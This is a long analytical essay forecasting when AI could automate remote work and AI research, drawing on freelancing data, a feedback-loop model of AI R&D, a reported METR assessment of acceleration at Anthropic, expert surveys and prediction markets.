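| Organisations eager to automate | They still have to redo most of the AI's work | They need far fewer people than similar organisations |
| New companies | They hire about as many people as older ones did | They produce as much with a fraction of the staff |
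| Months between major model releases | Effects level off until the next release | Effects keep growing |

Hours worked are a better measure of freelancing than spending or the number of contracts. Upwork reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings on those contracts therefore rose by about 65%, but these figures don't show whether people are working more hours or fewer.

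The evidence up to early 2026 favours the view that AI couldn't yet do the work. Demand on Upwork fell by only single digits in the most exposed categories, even though clients there can switch to AI in an afternoon. Around the same time, agents could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's staff know the models well and would have liked to automate their own work, but Epoch found in late 2026 that it would still have rejected or sent back everything the models produced in its test. The Danish result also supports this view, because it found no difference between firms that encourage AI and firms that don't, and slow adoption should have produced one.

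Some of the data also suggest slow adoption. Effects on payrolls and vacancies have kept growing steadily instead of jumping when a better model comes out, and employers often adjust by not replacing people who leave, which takes years. Most of the studies also end before the strongest systems appeared. Siddiq and Zhang's data, for example, stop in March 2026, eight months before Anthropic claimed a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

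If that score is accurate, the next year should provide a much better test. Upwork clients could buy acceptable designs, animations and web games from an AI for a large share of the projects they now give to people, with few obstacles to doing so. If the hours they buy from people for such projects don't fall sharply during 2027, the most likely reason is that an AI can pass the Index without being good enough for clients to use. If those hours do fall sharply while employment in ordinary firms holds steady, slow adoption is probably protecting the jobs in those firms.

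## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies face fewer obstacles than most employers when they automate their own work. They have new models months before their customers do, and their programmers can hand tasks to AI without outside approval. They also have more to gain, because better AI is their product. In many of the shortest forecasts, therefore, AI takes over most AI research while it is still poor at many other jobs, and the automated research then produces the abilities those jobs need.

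The length of the second stage depends on how much AI speeds up research and whether the speed-up keeps growing. Outsiders had little good evidence about either until November 2026, when METR published a study based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027.

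### A loop that can speed up or die out

A simple model of AI-driven research has two quantities. A is the level of AI software, measured by how much a developer can get out of a given number of chips. L is the amount of research labour, from people and AI together. The growth rate of A is proportional to

L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the labour doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. If β is 0.5, the same labour makes progress at half the pace once software is four times as good.

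While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. The extra labour eventually offsets the growing difficulty, so software improves at a steady rate.

Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating without any new chips, which forecasters call software-only acceleration. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

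Small differences between the exponents λ and β greatly change how quickly software improves. If software first takes four months to double, the tenth doubling takes a little over two months when λ exceeds β by 0.1, about 19 days when λ exceeds β by 0.3, and seven and a half months when λ is 0.1 below β.

In principle, past data could show which case is correct. In the steady period, software grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce, so dividing software's growth rate by the workforce's gives the ratio. But researchers also had more chips for experiments each year, and a calculation that ignores this attributes progress that depended on the chips to the workforce alone.

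### Experiments need chips

New training methods have to be tested before they are of much use, and tests need computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but increasing labour alone raises it by 46% if labour doubles and about 3.5-fold if labour grows tenfold.

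A fixed supply of chips can therefore stop the acceleration. If β is 0.7 and research compute grows along with software and labour, the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, which is more than β, so progress accelerates. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour's exponent of 0.55 counts, which is less than β, so each improvement takes longer than the last, however capable the AI researchers are.

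Greenblatt's formula is fairly favourable to labour, because it allows enough labour to make up for scarce chips. Labour can't make up for the wait in a project that takes six days of thinking and coding and four days of waiting for an experiment. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project from ten days to four, a speed-up of 2.5. A better AI could speed it up further only if it needed to run less of the experiment.

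AI might well be able to make the same research progress with less computing power. Researchers can save computing power by testing an idea on a small model first, stopping a failing run early or skipping an experiment whose result they can guess. Forecasters call skill at choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste". An AI with better taste would waste less chip time on useless experiments and learn more from each one it ran.

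Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, rule out software-only acceleration by assumption. In their model, algorithms improve because companies invest in computing power. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. The same history also fits models in which AI labour later replaces compute as the driver of algorithmic progress, because AI did hardly any research in most of those years.

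### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Its researchers held about 15 interviews and saw internal staff surveys, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency and test scores for unreleased models.

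The main public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement differed slightly from this measurement. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because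 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez says a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few contributions on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

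METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of chips, data or new ideas, and found no significant ones. It was not confident in that finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information.

These conclusions are hard to check. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the evidence were very uncertain how to combine it, and some disagreement remained within METR's team.

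Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but with those details redacted, outsiders can only partly check the curve and can't check the 80% share.

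The figure may also be somewhat out of date. METR (2026) pointed out in July that acceleration shows up in test scores only after a company has put its improvements into a model, so AI might already be speeding up research by more than the scores reflect.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

In mid-November, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's notes, compared Anthropic's acceleration with an earlier one. On the ordinary Epoch index, the best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, mostly because of OpenAI. Anthropic's rate rose by a similar factor only in late 2025, after which it caught up with OpenAI, so the combined frontier didn't speed up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024. Anthropic's might likewise have come from large-scale reinforcement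 learning that arrived a year late.

A late switch to reinforcement learning fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together. It also fits METR's finding about training compute, because using chips better can speed up progress without the number of chips growing faster. It does not explain why most of METR's team concluded from internal evidence that AI was now the main cause, but only people who have seen that evidence can judge how strong it is. A late switch should leave Anthropic's line steeper but straight, whereas a feedback loop should keep making it steeper.

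Much of the rise may also have come from a single jump. Anthropic calculated in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above its earlier trend, about five months of progress at the old rate, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR estimated, and a large part of the past year's progress came from one unusually good model.

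Tadepalli's explanation, published on 28 November, is more computing power for experiments, which Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy if AI makes its researchers more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but that doesn't cover compute used for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that accounting for experiment compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

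Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate. If research compute and labour rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the faster progress, measured in logarithms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The exact share is uncertain because Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. One could also say AI caused the extra spending, since the chips were worth buying only because AI could use them. But a loop that needs ever more chips is much easier to interrupt than one that runs on software alone.

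### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to extra compute or other inputs.

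According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI was making it twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on the tests it used. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

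Anthropic's estimates then rose quickly. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company put the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Documentation for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

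Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends partly on how one reads the policy. If AI caused 80% of a near-doubling, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. But as Cotra describes the conditions, they require only that total progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause.

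Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates that Claude would lead most of this work by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the work Claude already leads is probably easier than the work that remains.

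### Twice the progress takes much more than twice the labour

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises the productivity of the people who use it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of four to mean that a company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who do everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings.

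Cotra works backwards from a doubling of progress to the uplift it requires:

1. AI speeds up only the algorithmic part of effective compute, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, she uses a range of two to three.
2. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips hasn't changed, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which gives four to nine.
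3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She arrives at about ten.

She says an uplift of ten is much more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. It is as if each researcher had ten working days in every calendar day.

The second step is sensitive to the supply of chips. Under Greenblatt's exponents, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of 5.3 with no extra research compute, but only three if research compute has also doubled relative to its old trend. METR's estimate for total progress could therefore be right even if Cotra's tenfold figure is far too high.

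The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

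In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for using a small sample and coarse response options, and for counting one missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). It also objected that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the chance that AI might greatly speed it up before then. The November study suggests that this last objection was valid.

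Another estimate comes from the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, and says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried gave researchers an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and it seems doubtful that the new code is as concise, since long programs take almost no effort to write with AI.

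Outside Anthropic, the reported effects are smaller. Participants in a METR (2026) survey said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by three times. The reported speedup is larger because people also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR saw reasons to suspect that even these figures were too high.

### How the AI Futures Project dates an automated researcher

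By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to forecast the Automated Coder's arrival from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They had a clearer idea of what level of uplift would mark that milestone than of what time horizon or AI company revenue would.

A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The method uses the excess because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. The excess had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, it would reach 19 in May 2028.

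The date depended more on the doubling time than on the threshold. Anthropic's surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 was doubling every two months. After correcting for how far Mythos Preview was above the usual trend, the group estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would put the date at November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months.

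The present level of uplift was also uncertain. A METR experiment published in February found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

These dates for the Automated Coder come from weighing all three methods and other evidence, and are conditional on companies going as fast as they can.

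| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

METR's study came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI alone makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, which gives a speed of 1.72. Rounding the total to 2 and taking the 80% share in logarithms gives 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7.

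They had not forecast this in August. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. It also put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. In August, they had judged overall progress to be only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If both comparisons are right, AI is helping with research more than they expected it to at its current level of ability.

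They then estimated a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on who does the research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
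| Apply a small model by Davidson, assuming software-only acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI keeps getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments at its recent rate, with no further help from automation. It gives two dates, only one of which allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The third method also leaves out further automation. If the recent trends are real and AI continues to speed up research, these dates should be too late.

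The last method uses the AI Futures model, which simulates thousands of possible futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities. It keeps only the futures in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matches METR's estimate, then looks at when those futures reach the milestone. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because acceleration had risen even more steeply in most of the futures that reached 1.7 in November.

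Filtering on an outcome to which the model gave such a low probability is risky. If the August model was sound, that low probability was also a reason to doubt METR's estimate. Suppose METR would report an acceleration this high 80% of the time if it were real and 10% if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then raise their probability to only 25%. The authors decided instead that their model had been wrong, though they were still unsure why. They may well be right, but then the futures that passed the filter come from a model they know is flawed.

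Those futures also rely on a generous estimate of today's AI. In the median one, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the useless evaluations that public models designed for METR, although Anthropic's unreleased models may have better taste.

Each author still thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The agreement among their methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of the methods depend on one company's figures from a single year.

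### Reasons to expect a weaker loop

Erdil's doubts about messy research work and a fixed supply of chips, described earlier, are the main case for a weak loop.

METR's study doesn't directly contradict him, because Anthropic's AI labour and chip supply both grew quickly over the year it covered, so it can't show what would happen if only the labour grew. The study does count against the stronger claim that automating parts of a researcher's job would barely affect the pace of progress. METR had expected diminishing returns and the need for compute to prevent a large acceleration, but most of the team changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence.

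In September 2026 Naam argued that measurements of real work showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's later figures on its own researchers' tasks only partly support him. Agents' 80% horizon hardly grew, but they became much more successful at long tasks. An employee who has to check every result saves less time than the success rate suggests, so Naam may still be right that research as a whole has sped up less than benchmark scores have risen.

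METR lists several reasons for caution. AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models may be improving faster on those than on other tasks. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The errors could equally go the other way, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

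Zvi thinks the study should have surprised people less than it did. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Zvi changed his views only slightly, because the companies had already reported most of this. Forecasters who had discounted those reports as marketing had more to revise.

### From an automated researcher to an automated accountant

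A Superhuman AI Researcher might still be unable to do an accountant's job, because it could be excellent at designing training runs but poor at getting clients to send their receipts. METR measured faster progress only on well-specified tasks, and it was even less certain how far the acceleration extended to less well-specified ones.

The argument for a short gap is that automated AI research would be faster. If human researchers would need eight years to develop the missing abilities, research at ten times the pace would take less than ten months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a gap this short. The group would not give such a high chance of fully automated white-collar work before 2028 unless it thought that could follow an automated researcher within months.

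On Cotra's figures, however, a tenfold uplift in labour only roughly doubles the pace of progress, which would cut the eight-year gap to four years. The gap shrinks to months only if the feedback loop speeds up progress much more, so people who disagree about λ and β will also disagree about how soon AI can replace remote workers after it automates AI research.

Some of the missing research may also have to wait for events outside the laboratory. An AI that learns from its mistakes as an accountant may not learn whether it treated a transaction correctly until the tax authority asks about it a year later. Faster research wouldn't shorten that wait, but researchers could try to avoid it by building simulated clients, training on old files whose outcome is known, or finding a method that learns from far fewer examples, as people do. How much of a job an AI can learn in these ways is unknown,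 and it probably differs between accounting, which leaves good records, and work such as managing a team, which mostly doesn't.

A shortage of chips could also delay the use of such an AI after it exists. A company that has a Superhuman AI Researcher must decide whether to use its computing power for further research or for customers' work, such as accounting, and research may be more valuable for a while. Anthropic already uses models internally that its customers can't buy. An AI able to do nearly all remote work could therefore exist for some months before anyone outside the company could use it.

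## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

AI researchers as a group expect transformative AI much later than the forecasters who extrapolate from Anthropic's recent figures. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents to the latest survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had a median forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, expect a general AI system in the early 2030s. In a poll by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*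 (2026), 22% of researchers said AGI already existed.

| Who answered | When | What they were dating | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
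| The Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 or August 2028 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | A general AI system | November 2030 or October 2032 |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |

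Metaculus has two dates in each row because saved versions of the site from that month disagree.

None of these groups answered the 99% question from the 2023 dialogue. They all answered before METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, after which the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. The AI Impacts respondents answered first, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model in the earlier table with a one-hour time horizon.

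### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has recently published at any of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. For the latest survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2023 survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it. The definition includes physical work, so the date for remote work alone should be earlier.

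AI Impacts asks another randomly chosen group when every *occupation* will be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. The table shows the years by which each group gave a 50% chance to the outcome it was asked about.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

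An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. Because AI Impacts chose the groups at random, the gap must come mostly from how it asked the questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people asked about occupations gave later dates than people asked about tasks. They point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is especially hard to automate will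 probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and the other half gave its probability within a fixed number of years. In 2023, the date by which AI was 50% likely to be able to do every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

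Together, these effects are very large. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent said 20 years when asked how long it would take for automation of every task to become 50% likely, but 10% when asked how likely it was that every occupation would be automatable within 50 years. A journalist could report either figure as what AI researchers think, but Adamczewski found that the media and others have reported the results for tasks far more often than those for occupations.

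He combined the two questions and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than 2047 or 2116 alone, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Averaging also hides how much the respondents disagreed. Many put the probability that every occupation would be automatable by 2100 near zero and many put it near one, so an average near 50% describes few of them.

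Other forecasting surveys have had the same problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

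This suggests that researchers would give later dates for 99% of remote *jobs* than for 99% of remote *tasks*. Part of the gap would come from the real difference between jobs and tasks, and part from the wording alone.

### What the panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute's question is much closer to remote work. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Besides meeting the 90th-percentile standard described earlier, the AI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. An AI can therefore qualify while it is still too expensive for most employers, but a model that a company keeps for its own researchers doesn't count.

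The Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such an AI existed. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% for the first question. For the second, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s.

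These products are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across many people and may come from different experts. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 19%. Multiplying the medians works well if the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, which seems likely but can't be checked from the published medians.

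Another difficulty with asking what the panel will agree on is that the experts might take years to agree that an AI qualifies, or agree too early because it impresses them. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique of the panel's questions, acknowledges that researchers often ask people what others will say in order to get more honest answers.

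The same panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium", and another 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, which would count as transformative, compared with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. The difference may be partly because the Institute reports means for one question and medians for the other. But the experts may also think, as Cotra did in 2023, that AI could transform the world before it can do every kind of office work.

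### Markets that ask about remote work

The Manifold market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* is directly about remote workers. In December 2024, after 187 people had traded, it put the chance at 61%. That estimate is almost two years old. Traders also had little to gain by correcting a price they thought was wrong, because the stakes were mostly play money and the payout was three years away.

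Another Manifold question, on the year AGI will arrive, uses the drop-in remote worker to define AGI. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, and it must commonly make sense for employers to choose AI over a human. One participant suggested testing whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI to people. That would be a good survey question, because employers could answer it about their own firms without deciding what intelligence is. But the AI must also pass for human in a long interview with expert judges. A reader objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting that it was an AI.

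Metaculus's questions are less closely related to work. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass a long Turing test against expert judges, score well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from instructions. The assembly requirement could make this date later than the date for remote work, since no remote job requires robotic hands. But the system doesn't have to do a job, so it could also qualify years before it could work as an accountant. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the qualifying system would fall short of what the author would call AGI, though only seven people had traded.

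Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* uses an easier Turing test, language puzzles, a school maths exam and an old video game. These tests are even less informative about employment.

### The forecasters' record

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. AI systems achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such miss is weak evidence, since an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. But the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

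In its spring 2026 survey, the Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and superforecasters forecast 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, the old long-run rate. At that rate it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave a 50% chance of that only by 2030. The experts apparently expected growth to slow to about one doubling every three years after 2026. Some may have expected this less because of AI itself than because METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models.

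Some errors have been in the opposite direction. AI Impacts asked researchers about 18 specific tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and they gave later dates for 15 of them the second time. In December 2024, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was December 2026. By July 2026, the median was at least nine months later.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI has moved both earlier and later. In December 2024 the median was January 2032, and two months later it was April 2030. By October 2025 it was June 2033, and in February 2026 Longterm Wiki recorded April 2033. Both figures for July 2026 are earlier than that. Well-known individual forecasters followed a similar path. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) finds that only one of the forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved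 earlier.

A consistent forecaster can't predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expected to move her date earlier, she would move it now. Forecasters who see the same news will naturally move together, but a median that goes back and forth by three years within a year probably depends too much on the latest few models. Similarly, in AI Impacts' results, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

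Forecasters' errors on near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputations on political questions that were settled within about a year, and it takes 25 years to build a record on questions 25 years out. An expert who underestimates how fast AI will improve on benchmarks may also still be right about when it can do people's jobs, because the two can progress at different rates. Suppose she expects AGI in 2050, with 12 years for AI to gain the necessary abilities and another 12 for it to become reliable, affordable and available. If abilities improve twice as fast as she thought, her date moves to 2044. It would move to 2038 only if the second stage also took half as long.

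I would therefore correct the surveys towards earlier dates, but by less than the misses on benchmarks suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them had shortened their estimates and none was especially reliable. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion and that the forecasts can't settle the matter.

### Who answers, and what they have to gain

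Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, compared with 15% in 2023. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, that it pays respondents, and that about 95% of those who started the survey in 2023 finished it. People who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner but were less likely to respond, so in that respect the survey's dates are slightly too late. Nonresponse bias is probably small compared with the 56-year effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

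More seriously, the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, according to the survey paper, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. As of November 2026, the main evidence for short timelines came from inside one of those companies, and academics who answered the survey in December 2024 had not seen it.

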